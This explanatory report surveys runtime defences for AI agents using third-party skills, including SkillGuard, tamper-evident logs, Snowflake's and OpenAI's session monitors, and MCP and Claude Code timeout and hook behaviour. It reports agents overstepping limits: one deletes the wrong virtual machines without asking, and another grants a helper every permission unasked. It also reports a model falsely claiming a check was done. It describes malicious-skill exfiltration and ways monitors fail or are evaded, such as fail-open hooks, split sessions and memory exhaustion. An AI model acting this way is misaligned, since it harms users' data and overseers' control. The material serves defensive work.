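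The runs also barely tested harms other than data theft. All but one of the pairs involved stolen data, and in the exception the skill sent out falsified content. This gate cannot catch harm that stays on the machine. The paper is a new preprint, and its findings need independent replication with more attacks and with ordinary encrypted services.

### How SkillGuard performed

The 100% for SkillGuard in the table is misleading because an attack counts as attempted only if it reaches the network. SkillGuard stops attacks before the script starts, so the attacks it blocks are never counted, and any that are counted have already passed it. A fairer comparison is the share of malicious runs in which an attack succeeded, which was 22.2% with SkillGuard and 33.3% without a gate. Even this is weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with only nine malicious runs in each case, with two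 successful attacks under SkillGuard and three without a gate.

SkillGuard's log shows that the attacks succeeded because SkillGuard classified their commands as shell execution, which the policy allowed. SkillGuard did not consider the destination when making this decision.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on a larger scale. They wrote manifests for 50 skills from Skill-Inject, basing each one on the skill's harmless version. They then ran two malicious versions of each skill, one subtle and one obvious, on Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Claude Code. This gave 150 runs for each kind of attack, and a language model judged whether each attack succeeded.

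| Measure | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks that succeeded | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| Obvious attacks that succeeded | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 87.1% | 80.6% |

SkillGuard thus prevented roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Its effect varied between agents. The success rate of subtle attacks fell from 24% to 6% on Codex CLI but only from 78% to 54% on Gemini CLI. On Claude Code, there was little for SkillGuard to prevent, because only two of the 50 subtle attacks succeeded without it. Pan and colleagues attribute this low number partly to the agent's caution and partly to its failure to finish complicated tasks, including malicious ones.

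The drop in completed tasks came entirely from Codex CLI, which completed 40 of 41 tasks without SkillGuard and 32 with it. These were legitimate tasks carried out with malicious skills, so the figures aren't a false-positive rate for harmless skills. SkillGuard also increased token use by about 25% on average. Codex CLI took nearly twice as long with SkillGuard, often because it replanned after a refusal. Claude Code took 43% less time because it tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked something.

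SkillGuard could protect an attentive user better than the test shows, because the researchers approved every request for a capability in the manifest. But in ordinary use, a skill's author could supply the manifest and declare whatever capabilities the attack needs, so the protection may be weaker than in the test.

Most of the attacks that got through used capabilities the skill legitimately needed. One was an instruction for an email skill to forward the whole inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". SkillGuard allowed it because the manifest already permitted the skill to send email. Pan and colleagues propose adding permitted domains to the manifest. This would stop uploads to unfamiliar servers, but not theft through the user's own mail provider or to the task's intended recipient.

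### A log that can support a verdict

After a run, the user may want proof that the gate worked, and an ordinary log is weak proof if someone could have edited it. RuntimeTickets writes a tamper-evident log. Each component that adds records, such as the gate or the validator, has a secret key that it keeps outside the agent's container. In a keyed chain of this kind, each record receives a fingerprint

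*t*ᵢ = *F*(*k*, recordᵢ, *t*ᵢ₋₁),

where *k* is the key, *F* is a function that nobody can compute without the key, and *t*ᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous record. Changing or removing a record in the middle breaks the chain. A closing record reveals whether someone has cut off the end.

A program without a language model then reads the log and gives one of three verdicts on each condition in the ticket:

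- **Violated:** an authentic record shows a send that broke the condition. This verdict stands even if other records are missing.
- **Supported:** the log is complete, no operation is still open, and the records contain the evidence that the condition held.
- **Unknown:** anything else, including a broken chain or a missing record.

The "unknown" verdict prevents a gap in the log from being mistaken for evidence that nothing went wrong. If the proxy crashed halfway through the report run, an ordinary log might contain no suspicious send and look clean, whereas here the verdict would be "unknown".

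A malicious skill can still receive a verdict of "supported". In one malicious run that Gao and colleagues describe, the agent tried to send system information to the task's recipient over an encrypted connection. The gate deferred the send and then allowed the legitimate document. Because the forbidden send never took effect, the verdict on every condition was "supported", as in the harmless run, and the attempt was visible only as a refusal in the log. The log also records whether each refusal came from the host's list, the host's budget or a specific condition in the ticket, so an administrator can distinguish an attack from a list that is too short.

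To test the log, the researchers recomputed all 3,009 gate decisions in 246 logs from the main experiment and got the same result every time. They then made 8,400 altered versions of a separate set of 195 logs, for which they had kept the keys. Some versions had changed or missing records, and others contained records from a different run. None received a false "supported" verdict. In 3,840 further tests, they removed single pieces of evidence from intact logs, which never changed any other verdict to "supported".

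In these tests, the program handled the tested kinds of damage correctly, but the guarantee depends on who holds the keys. A malicious skill can't reach them, so it can't rewrite the log unnoticed. An administrator who has the keys could write a false log with valid fingerprints. An outside auditor would therefore need someone other than the audited organisation to hold the keys or receive regular copies of the latest fingerprints.

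## Models that read whole sessions: Snowflake's and OpenAI's monitors

The gates in the previous section check actions one at a time. Some harm is visible only across many actions, so a few companies have a language model read the record of a whole session, from the user's first request to the end of the work. Snowflake, a cloud data company, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and a coding agent called Codex, both run such monitors on agents their own employees use. Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that its monitor had flagged and confirmed a problem in 21. OpenAI's monitor can pause an agent's work, but the company warns that harm can happen before the pause.

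The figures below concern employees who misuse an agent and agents that go beyond their instructions. None comes from a test with malicious skills, so the evidence about those is indirect. A malicious skill would often leave a similar record, though, because the agent does something the user didn't ask for.

### Harm spread over many steps

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user gave GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed folders of code. Someone may have lost unsaved work. The commands were ordinary clean-up commands, so a monitor could notice the mistake only by comparing the names of the machines with those in the request.

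In another case, the same model wrote in a research draft that an equation had been checked, although it had information showing this was untrue. Adding a sentence to a document is harmless in itself, and only the earlier steps showed that this one was false.

The author of a malicious skill could spread an attack over a session in the same way. Suppose a user asks for sales totals by region and later for a web page about the project. The skill has the agent copy the customer list into the project folder to calculate the totals. Two hours later, it has the agent publish the whole folder. Each step serves a request, but together they put the customer list on the internet. Taint tracking might catch this if the list carried a label. A model that reads the session could catch it without a label, because it can compare what the user wanted to publish with what the agent published.

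### From events to a verdict

Snowflake calls its monitor Dangerous Agent Activity Detection. It works in two stages, a quick screening of every session and a closer examination of the suspicious ones, with some preparation before and after:

1. **Collecting.** The system converts messages, tool calls, results and times from different agents into one ordered list of events.
2. **Redacting.** It removes access keys and replaces users' identities with aliases that stay the same within a session. A final scan searches for sensitive data that the first pass missed. If it finds any, the system rejects the session and sends none of it to the model.
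3. **Splitting.** It cuts long sessions into overlapping pieces, always between two events, and keeps each event's identifier.
4. **Screening.** A small, cheap model clears the sessions that appear harmless.
5. **Examining.** A stronger model examines the rest with additional context, such as the employee's role and the work they have permission to do. It returns a decision, the supporting evidence, a short explanation and a confidence score.
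6. **Combining.** The system merges the findings from all pieces into one result for the session. A reviewer can go from each finding to the events behind it.

If the model crashes or returns an unusable answer, the system records a failure and doesn't count the session as harmless. Human reviewers can confirm a finding, mark the activity as authorised or ask for more context. They have to give a reason, and nobody can overwrite their decision.

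Redaction can destroy evidence if it replaces every secret with the same word. Each secret needs its own substitute, as with the keyed hashes suggested for logs, so that the monitor can match a secret the agent read to one it later sent.

Splitting a session causes a similar problem. If a session of 200 events is cut into pieces of 50 that overlap by 10, an agent could read a secret at event 20 and send it at event 180, and no piece would contain both events. The overlap helps only with events that are close together. To connect distant events, the monitor has to carry a summary forward, which may leave out the detail that matters, or compare the pieces afterwards.

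The two stages save money at some cost in detection. Let *c*₁ be the cost of screening a session, *c*₂ the cost of examining it and *q* the share that the first stage passes on. The average cost is

*c*₁ + *qc*₂.

If examining a session takes 50 times as much compute as screening it, and the first stage passes on 2% of sessions, the two stages together use on average twice the compute of screening alone, compared with 50 times for examining every session. But harmful sessions that the first stage misses never reach the second, just as files that a scan misses never reach a sandbox test. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful sessions it receives, the two together catch only 81%.

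### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake ran its monitor on a fixed set of internal records. Reviewers then examined the flagged sessions, comparing the original request with the agent's actions, the evidence of permission and the outcome.

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate, not yet confirmed | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
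| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

The precision was therefore about 3.4%, or one confirmed case for every 29 sessions reviewed. Even if all 28 open cases turned out to be real, it would rise only to 8.0%. This is in the range that the earlier base-rate calculation gave for a registry, but here the figure was measured on actual work.

Most of the false alarms came from engineers who were reviewing security, fixing broken environments, checking permissions, analysing usage data or optimising code as part of their jobs. An engineer testing whether a server rejects unauthorised users sends much the same requests as an intruder would. The engineer is responsible for the server, but that may be recorded only in a staff directory or a work order that the agent never opened. Snowflake found that neither the technique used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for this context. It now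 plans to give its monitor information about ownership, permission, the scope of the request and the actual effect before an alert is escalated.

The 21 confirmed cases included agents that exceeded their instructions as well as misuse by employees. Another control had already blocked some of the attempts, so fewer than 21 were harmful.

This is a vendor's report on its own product. It has no information about missed cases, because the reviewers examined only flagged sessions. It also doesn't give the number of sessions scanned, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate. Snowflake warns against treating the results as a measure of accuracy in production. Snowflake also built the version under review to detect misuse by users, not agent misbehavior in general.

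A second post by Snowflake describes two trials of a broader version of the monitor. The first covered about 6,000 sessions by employees whose job is to attack the company's systems to test them. The monitor initially found risky activity by every one of these testers, but raised no alert once it took their permissions into account. That is a good result for reducing false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would notice a tester who exceeded the permitted scope, or a malicious skill running on a tester's machine.

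In the second trial, which covered about 12,000 sessions by ordinary engineering staff, the monitor flagged three people. One alert correctly identified an agent that had shut down a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing development work that resembled mapping a network. Three other models read every session, including those the monitor had cleared, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. This could have revealed cases the monitor had missed, but Snowflake gives no count of them.

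Snowflake now checks about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. If each took 15 minutes to review, that would be up to nine hours of work a day. At a precision of 3.4%, reviewers would confirm about one case a day, although the current version may well be more precise than the one behind the 610 sessions. Snowflake also reports an accuracy of 98.2% for fast decision models but doesn't name the test data. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, because if one session in 200 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.5% of the time.

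### What OpenAI monitors, and how quickly

OpenAI expanded its monitoring several times in the summer of 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use by employees, the model took actions nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole session as it develops. If the agent seems to be crossing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

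OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no numbers. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the agent was allowed to stop. The low rating fits the outcome, because the command timed out before taking effect and did no damage, but the monitor played no part in preventing that damage.

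In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Small classifiers first examine the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

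OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If an important security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble, much longer than the 35 seconds that the report-mailing run in the sample log took.

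The pause rule stops a session unless it is cleared within half an hour. Applied to Snowflake's flagged sessions, it would have stopped the 26 that needed more context and any authorised work that took longer than that to clear. OpenAI limits such interruptions by reserving the rule for the most serious alerts.

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies widely between tasks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing is monitored, so the total computing power used for monitoring is unknown.

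OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar monitor for customers' sessions, which started with the model's release in September. It runs alongside the agent and can automatically pause or end a conversation. In some products, the user can read an explanation and resume, but conversations held through OpenAI's programming interface can't continue once stopped. When a customer's program sends requests without an identifier linking them, the monitor still checks each one and can send an alert, but it can't assemble them into a session or pause them automatically.

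OpenAI's monitor reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before acting), which OpenAI doesn't show to customers in raw form. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to this reasoning did substantially better than monitors that had only the actions. But the customer knows who owns a server and who may test it. Snowflake plans to combine both kinds of information by feeding safety signals from OpenAI into its own monitor.

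### How many flags at each severity

OpenAI's monitor rates behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 1 or 2 covers lesser problems, such as overstating success. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not have expected and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Severity 4 is for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan.

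The published counts for Astra come from a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 earlier tasks from its employees' use of Codex and removed the last turn of each conversation. It then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new last turn, while another model simulated the results of their tool calls. The monitor rated only the new turns.

| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks (about 10,550) | 13.62% of tasks (about 7,380) |
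| 3 | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| 4 | None | None |

For Astra, the monitor raised more than 200 low-severity flags for each one at severity 3. No team could investigate them all, so a severity scale is as important as the decision to flag. These counts are based on the monitor's own ratings, not on cases that a person confirmed, so they don't show its precision. Errors occur even at the top level, which in earlier use was triggered only by false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor.

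Astra received 53% fewer flags at severity 3, which could mean that it misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that a sharp fall in incidents in later models could be a reason for more worry, because the models might have learned to evade the monitor. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is often shorter and contains less of the evidence that a monitor needs. But at least part of the improvement is probably real, because in a separate test in simulated workplaces, Astra caused unwanted outcomes such as unapproved purchases in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

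One of OpenAI's published examples shows how the monitor can help with skills. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Without asking first, the agent gave the helper every available permission for several services and turned off approval for individual actions. This resembles the "weakened access" category of skill attacks, and the monitor flagged it at severity 3 even though the user had asked for a helper of this kind.

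### Departures from past runs

An anomaly detector instead learns what earlier runs looked like and flags any run that differs from them, without needing a description of harmful behaviour.

A simple version counts which event usually follows which. Suppose the report script has run 200 times. After opening its mail settings, it connected to the mail server 198 times and stopped with an error twice. Assume there are ten possible kinds of event, and add one to each count so that an event nobody has seen before doesn't get a probability of zero. The detector then gives each event a surprise score of −ln *P*, where *P* is its estimated probability:

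- Connecting to the mail server: *P* = 199/210, surprise 0.05.
- Opening the credential file: *P* = 1/210, surprise 5.3.

The detector adds up or averages these scores and flags runs above a threshold. The unusual file in the malicious version of the report skill would stand out immediately, provided the earlier runs were harmless.

If an administrator sets the threshold so that 1% of past harmless runs would exceed it, about 1% of future harmless runs will too, as long as people's work stays the same. With 18,000 sessions a day, that would be about 180 false alarms a day, five times the most alerts, true or false, that Snowflake's monitor now raises. Many would come from people doing something legitimate for the first time. The detector measures how unusual a run is, and Snowflake's review suggests that unusual technique is weak evidence of harm.

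New skills are the hardest case because they have no past runs. If a skill steals data from its first day, the theft becomes part of the baseline, and the detector would flag a run without theft. A harmless skill can also take a long time to build up a useful record. A skill that writes a monthly report runs only 12 times a year. If it needs a certain step in one run out of ten, there is a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that the step never appears in the first year, and its first appearance after that would look suspicious.

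Updates cause the same difficulty. A new version may contact a new server because the author added a feature or because an attacker took over the account, and you can't tell which from the old runs. Changing the model can also change what gets flagged. In OpenAI's simulation, a different model was given the same tasks, and the share with low-severity flags fell from 19% to 14%, while flags for searching for credentials became more common. A baseline recorded with one model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the skill hasn't changed.

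Combining the runs of many users gives more data sooner but makes anyone with an unusual job look suspicious. Keeping a separate baseline for each combination of skill hash and model is a sensible compromise. When the skill hash or the model changes, the administrator can require approval for sends and deletions until there are enough new runs.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A model can evaluate an action before it takes effect, while the agent keeps working, or after the session ends. Codex also has Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

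| Monitor | When it decides | Delay for the user | Harm that can happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Before a command runs | A wait at each checked command | None from a command it blocks |
| OpenAI's monitor for Astra | While the agent works | None unless it pauses the session | Anything done before the pause |
| Snowflake's review of 610 sessions | Afterwards, from stored records | None | Anything done in the session |

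In a run with 100 tool calls, a one-second check on each call adds less than two minutes in total, but a ten-second check adds almost 17. A gate that doesn't use a model is much faster. Thoroughly reading the whole session before every action would also take a lot of computation, because the model would have to process the growing record each time. A late review reads the session once, after it ends. It also covers everything the agent went on to do, whereas a blocking monitor has to decide when the agent has read a password but not yet done anything with it.

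A false alarm after the session costs only a reviewer's time, but a wrong block also interrupts the user. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is correct, *H* the harm that blocking would prevent and *F* the cost of a needless interruption. Blocking is worthwhile if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

With Snowflake's precision of 3.4%, *H* has to be at least 28 times *F*. If an interruption takes ten minutes, the harm it prevents must be at least as bad as losing about four hours and 40 minutes of work. The theft of a customer database easily meets this condition, but an agent exaggerating its success usually doesn't. The same monitor could therefore hold back an email to an unknown recipient but only log a doubtful summary.

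This is a reason to choose when to check based on the action. The agent should wait for a decision before it sends a message, makes a payment or deletes something without a backup, because these actions are hard or impossible to undo. It can usually read files and write drafts without waiting, and a monitor can examine that work later. Another option is to hold outgoing mail for a few minutes, which gives a slower monitor time to read the session while the agent continues.

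Late review can still prevent harm when an attack takes time. If a skill adds a login key that the attacker plans to use next week, an alert after 30 minutes leaves plenty of time to remove it. If a skill steals a password, the owner can change it, perhaps before anyone uses it. But if a skill has already sent a customer list to a stranger, the alert comes too late to get it back.

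## Time limits in agent programs: MCP and Claude Code

Unlike the monitors described so far, which check whether an action is harmful, a time limit ends a wait or a piece of work after a fixed period, whether the cause is an attack, a bug or a slow server. Most harnesses have several time limits, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adds rules for calls to outside services. When a limit expires, the agent stops waiting, but the work often continues. In Claude Code, for example, most shell commands that reach their time limit keep running in the background.

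### Which limit catches which failure

A skill can waste time or money in several ways, and no single limit catches them all.

| Limit on | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One call | A hung process, or a service that never replies | A loop of short calls |
| The whole run | Any run that lasts too long, including a loop | A fast loop that spends a lot before time runs out |
| Time without output or progress | A process that has stopped working | A process that prints the same line forever |
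| Number of steps | A loop | One very long or expensive step |
| Tokens or money | Runaway spending on the model | A hung process, which uses no tokens |

Any time limit can also stop work that would have succeeded, usually because a service is slow. For example, a mail server might need three minutes to accept a report. Until it does, the program can't distinguish it from a server that will never accept the report, so a two-minute limit would stop both attempts.

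Limits also interact. If a run has at most *n* steps, each with up to *T* for the tool call and *m* for the model's reply, it can last up to

*n*(*T* + *m*).

With 50 steps and ten minutes per call, the tool calls alone could take more than eight hours, so a step limit is a poor substitute for a time limit on the whole run. If a harness has no such time limit, an operator can add one from outside, for example with the Unix command `timeout`, which ends a program after a set period.

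An inner limit should expire before the outer one. Suppose `send_report.py` tries the mail server three times and waits 60 seconds each time, while the harness waits two minutes for the script. The harness stops waiting just as the third attempt begins, and that attempt may still succeed. One remedy is to pass the remaining time to each call, so that the script can skip an attempt it has no time to finish. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), an open-source framework for agents built on small language models, includes this feature under the name "timeout propagation".

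### Default limits

MCP recommends time limits but sets no values. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the specification released in July 2026, a program should set a timeout for every request it sends, and developers should be able to adjust each timeout. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), has almost the same rule.

Claude Code's limits are more specific. Anthropic's *Tools reference* and *Hooks reference* give the values below. The limits on hooks matter because a gate like SkillGuard depends on them.

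| Limit on | Default | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | 2 minutes | Up to 10 minutes at the model's request, more if the settings allow it |
| Command, HTTP or MCP hook before a tool call | 10 minutes | Adjustable for each hook |
| Hook that asks a model for one decision | 30 seconds | Adjustable for each hook |
| Hook that starts a second agent to check something | 60 seconds | Adjustable for each hook |
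| Hooks at the end of a session | 1.5 seconds in total | Up to 60 seconds |
| Multiple-choice question to the user | No limit | 1, 5 or 10 minutes |

The model chooses the time limit for each shell command, so a line in SKILL.md could lead it to set the full ten minutes. An administrator can change the default and the maximum, but the highest limit the model can set is the larger of the two. Lowering only the maximum to one minute would therefore still allow a limit of two minutes, which is the default.

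According to OpenClaw's January documentation, *Bash tool* (2026), OpenClaw moves a command to the background after ten seconds and kills it after 30 minutes unless the call specifies another limit. The agent can therefore get back to work quickly, and the command can't run indefinitely. If the administrator has disabled the tool for managing background commands, the agent has to wait until the command finishes or reaches the limit.

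In Claude Code, how long a background command can run depends on where it started. If a subagent (a second agent that handles part of the task) started it while the main agent waited, the command stops when the subagent gives its final response. A command started in the main conversation keeps running after the final answer, except in non-interactive mode, where it ends shortly afterwards. The two-minute limit therefore doesn't protect against a malicious script, which could outlast it by being slow.

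### From the timeout to the model's next step

Suppose the mail server is slow and `send_report.py` is still waiting after two minutes. Claude Code moves the script to the background and notifies the model. The notification includes the time limit, a task ID and the path of the file that receives the script's output. The model can work on something else and read that file later.

Claude Code makes exceptions for three kinds of command, which it stops at the time limit instead: commands that start with `sleep`, commands that run `git` anywhere, and compound commands that it can't fully parse. A variable such as `${VAR}` is enough to make a compound command unparseable, so a timeout can stop a command in one skill but not in another skill that does the same work. Stopping `git` partway can leave a lock file that blocks later `git` commands.

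When the tool belongs to an MCP server, a timeout proceeds as follows:

1. **The harness stops waiting and cancels the request.** If it communicates with a local server through the server's standard input and output, it sends a cancellation message with the request's ID. If it uses HTTP, it closes the response stream, and the server must treat that as a cancellation.
2. **The server should stop.** It should also free any resources and send no reply. But it may ignore the cancellation if the work has finished or can't be cancelled.
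3. **The harness should ignore a late reply.** The reply and the cancellation can cross on the way.
4. **The model receives an error.** Depending on the harness, this may include the output produced so far.

The third step can discard the only evidence that a request succeeded. If the mail left just before the cancellation arrived, the server's late reply would show this, but the model receives only the timeout and may send the report again. The harness could follow the rule and still log the late reply, which would help an investigator. Without that log entry, the harness can't distinguish a request that the server stopped from one that finished a moment earlier, because the server doesn't acknowledge the cancellation.

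Over HTTP, a brief network fault can have the same effect as a deliberate cancellation. The July 2026 revision removed the option of resuming a broken stream, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The client must now resend the request with a new ID that doesn't link it to the old one, so the server may do the same work twice.

An error message can leave out the cause of a failure. On Linux, an administrator can cap the memory that Claude Code's shell commands use. If the commands exceed the cap, the operating system kills one of them, but the result doesn't mention memory. The model may then run the same command again, which will probably fail the same way. When a command fails with more than about 10,000 characters of output, Claude Code gives the model only an excerpt from the start and end, which may omit the line that explains the failure.

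### Stopping a process and its children

Cancellation usually depends on the tool's code. The documentation for cxxmcp, a library for building MCP programs, advises developers to check whether the client has cancelled before each resource-intensive operation and between steps that wait. A tool that never checks will run to the end, even if the harness has stopped waiting.

The operating system can end a process by force, but a sudden stop can leave half-written files. The first version of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2024), therefore describes a gradual shutdown for local servers. The client closes the server's input and waits for the server to exit. If it does not exit, the client sends SIGTERM, a signal that lets the program clean up first. As a last resort, the client sends SIGKILL, which ends the program immediately.

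These signals may not reach programs the process has started. On Linux and macOS, a child process can keep running after its parent ends. A harness can put a command and its children in one process group and signal the whole group, but a child can move to a different group. Running the skill in a container is more reliable, because stopping the container ends every process inside it.

None of this affects other computers. If the script has already handed the report to the mail server, killing the script won't stop delivery. A timeout in the log is therefore weak evidence that the work has ended. An investigator also needs the events that show each process ending and any child processes still running, such as event 14 in the sample log.

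### Keeping slow work alive

Background execution prevents some wrongful stops because the harness can stop waiting while the work continues. Progress messages also help by giving the harness a reason to wait longer. MCP allows a client to restart its timeout clock whenever the server reports progress, but recommends a maximum time regardless of progress.

For example, a harness could allow 30 seconds without progress and ten minutes in total. A four-minute job that reports every ten seconds would finish. The harness would disconnect a hung server after 30 seconds, and would wait ten minutes before disconnecting one that kept reporting progress without finishing. The four-minute job would fail if the harness had only a fixed 30-second limit, and the agent would wait ten minutes for the hung server if it had only the ten-minute limit.

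Progress messages are weak evidence that anything useful is happening. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can send them at any frequency or not at all. The progress value must increase each time, but the server doesn't have to give a total, so a program stuck in a loop could report 1, 2, 3 and so on indefinitely. Some healthy servers send no progress messages, so a short limit on time without a message would stop their slower jobs.

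For very long jobs, the Model Context Protocol has an optional extension called *Tasks*. The server immediately returns a task ID and then does the work, while the client checks the status at intervals. Each request is short, so the job can run longer than an ordinary per-call time limit. The client should save the ID in persistent storage so it can resume checking after a crash. In one example from the documentation, the client checks every five seconds and the task has a lifetime of one hour.

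The server decides for each request whether to use a task, and the client can't require one. Once a task's lifetime has passed, the server may mark it as failed and delete it, so an agent that returns too late may lose the result of a job that succeeded. The server only has to acknowledge a request to cancel a task, and the task may still finish normally. A careful client would keep checking the status after cancelling, although the rules allow it to stop tracking the task immediately.

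### When the monitor itself times out

A gate can also hang or crash. The harness then either "fails open" and lets the action proceed unchecked, or "fails closed" and refuses it. If it fails closed, every gate failure also interrupts the agent's work.

Failing closed can disrupt many runs even when the monitor is reliable. If one check in 1,000 fails at random and a run needs 100 checks, about 9.5% of runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) will have at least one wrongly refused action. With the same random failures, failing open would leave only one action in 1,000 unchecked. But a malicious skill may be able to slow the check, perhaps with a very long script, and so choose which action goes unchecked.

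A command hook in Claude Code blocks a tool call by exiting with code 2 or returning a decision to deny it. If the hook exits with another error code and returns no valid decision, Claude Code usually fails open, meaning the action goes ahead. Administrators can change this by setting `onFailure` to `block` in version 2.1.295 or later. HTTP hooks, which send the details to a web service for checking, also fail open by default and have the same setting.

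Anthropic lists `onFailure` only for command and HTTP hooks. If a hook calls a tool on an MCP server, the action continues even when the tool returns an error or the server isn't connected. An organisation that needs a strict gate should therefore use a command or HTTP hook and avoid the `async` option, which runs the hook in the background and can't hold up the action. For firm prohibitions, Anthropic recommends the permission system rather than a hook's command filter.

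Claude Code cancels a hook that reaches its own time limit. Because the hook has returned no decision, the action probably proceeds under the ordinary permission rules unless `onFailure` prevents it. Anyone who relies on a hook to block actions should test what happens when it hangs as well as when it crashes, because a program may handle the two cases differently.

The ten-minute default is also very long for a gate. If the checking service goes down without closing its connections, every tool call could wait ten minutes before timing out. Anthropic's example of an HTTP hook for checking commands sets a 30-second timeout.

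A memory limit can create a security gap. Claude Code's optional memory cap can apply to hooks as well as shell commands, but it always exempts hooks that can block an action. Otherwise, a skill could use up the memory, causing the operating system to kill the blocking hook, and the action would go through.

A person who approves actions can also fail to answer. Claude Code's permission prompts never expire, so an unattended agent stops at the first action that needs approval. Users can set Claude Code's multiple-choice questions to expire, in which case the model continues on its own judgement. Treating the two differently is sensible as long as nobody uses a multiple-choice question to approve a payment or a deletion.

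Automated gates could use the same division. If the monitor stops working, the harness could let reversible work continue and hold everything else until the monitor works again. RuntimeTickets similarly defers a send that it can't check.

### Loops and repeated calls

An agent in a loop can stay within every per-call limit. Suppose the report skill tells the model to read `sales.csv`, but the file doesn't exist. The model gets an error within milliseconds, tries again and gets the same error. The monitor finds no harmful action, but each attempt adds to the bill.

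The simplest detector stores a hash of each call's tool name, arguments and result, and raises an alarm when the same hash appears several times in a row. The hash includes the result because a repeated call may be legitimate. For example, a developer's agent often runs the same tests after each change, and the output shows whether the change worked. Status checks on a long task need their own limit, such as the task's lifetime, because they can return the same answer for an hour while the work goes well.

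An agent may loop through several steps, such as editing a file, running a test and undoing the edit, so the detector should also look for repeated sequences. Small differences can hide a loop as well. If each error message contains the current time, no two results will have the same hash. A detector can remove times and temporary file names before comparing results, but it still can't recognise a model that keeps trying slightly different commands with no chance of success.

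With caching, the harness stores the first result of a call and returns it when the model repeats the call, instead of running the call again. This suits searches and other read-only calls, but the stored result may be out of date. The July 2026 revision of MCP requires servers to state how long a client may reuse lists of tools and the contents of resources, but not the results of tool calls. To cache those, the harness has to know which tools only read. Caching a tool that sends messages would prevent accidental duplicates, but if the user wanted to send the same message twice, the model would receive "sent" for a second message that never went out. Caching also doesn't end the loop, because the model still receives a result and can repeat the call.

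A step cap ends any loop, including one that the detector misses. In Claude Code, the `maxTurns` setting limits how many turns a subagent can take. When a subagent reaches the limit, Claude Code returns its work marked as partial, and the main agent can resume the subagent. The main agent could keep resuming a subagent that is making no progress, so the main run needs a limit too.

The right cap depends partly on the model. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models maths problems with either the right tools or only unsuitable ones. Claude 4.6 called at least one tool in 15% of problems without the right tools, down from 66% with them. Llama 3 8B, a small older model, did so in 93%, up from 91%. These rates don't measure how many calls a model made per problem, but they suggest that some models will waste steps on tools that can't help them.

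### What extra tool use cost one agent

More planning and tool use can raise costs without improving the results. Mittal (2026) tested this in *ChromaFlow* with 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web searches and file handling. The study compared a baseline agent with a version that had more elaborate planning and recovery procedures.

| Measure | Baseline | Expanded version |
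|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29 of 53 | 27 of 53 |
| Mentions of timeouts in the logs | 769 | 939 |
| Mentions of tool failures in the logs | 170 | 282 |
| Estimated cost | $197 | $232 |

The expanded version cost 17% more, and mentions of tool failures appeared 66% more often in its logs. Its lower score could easily be chance, because each version had only one full run, and the expanded version gained four correct answers while losing six. The log counts may overstate the increase in failures, since a single timeout can produce several mentions. The results are therefore stronger evidence that extra tool use can be wasteful than that it makes answers worse.

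Mittal attributes part of the waste to retries that could not succeed. Trying again can help when a service is briefly overloaded, but not when a file is missing or a provider is unavailable. The paper recommends limiting retries for each task and each tool, and treating some failures as final. A third run tested the search provider before starting and banned changes during the run. It gave 30 correct answers and took about 18% less time than the baseline. Mittal describes it as substantially more expensive, although its estimated cost of $186 is below the baseline's $197. The two estimates may include different costs.

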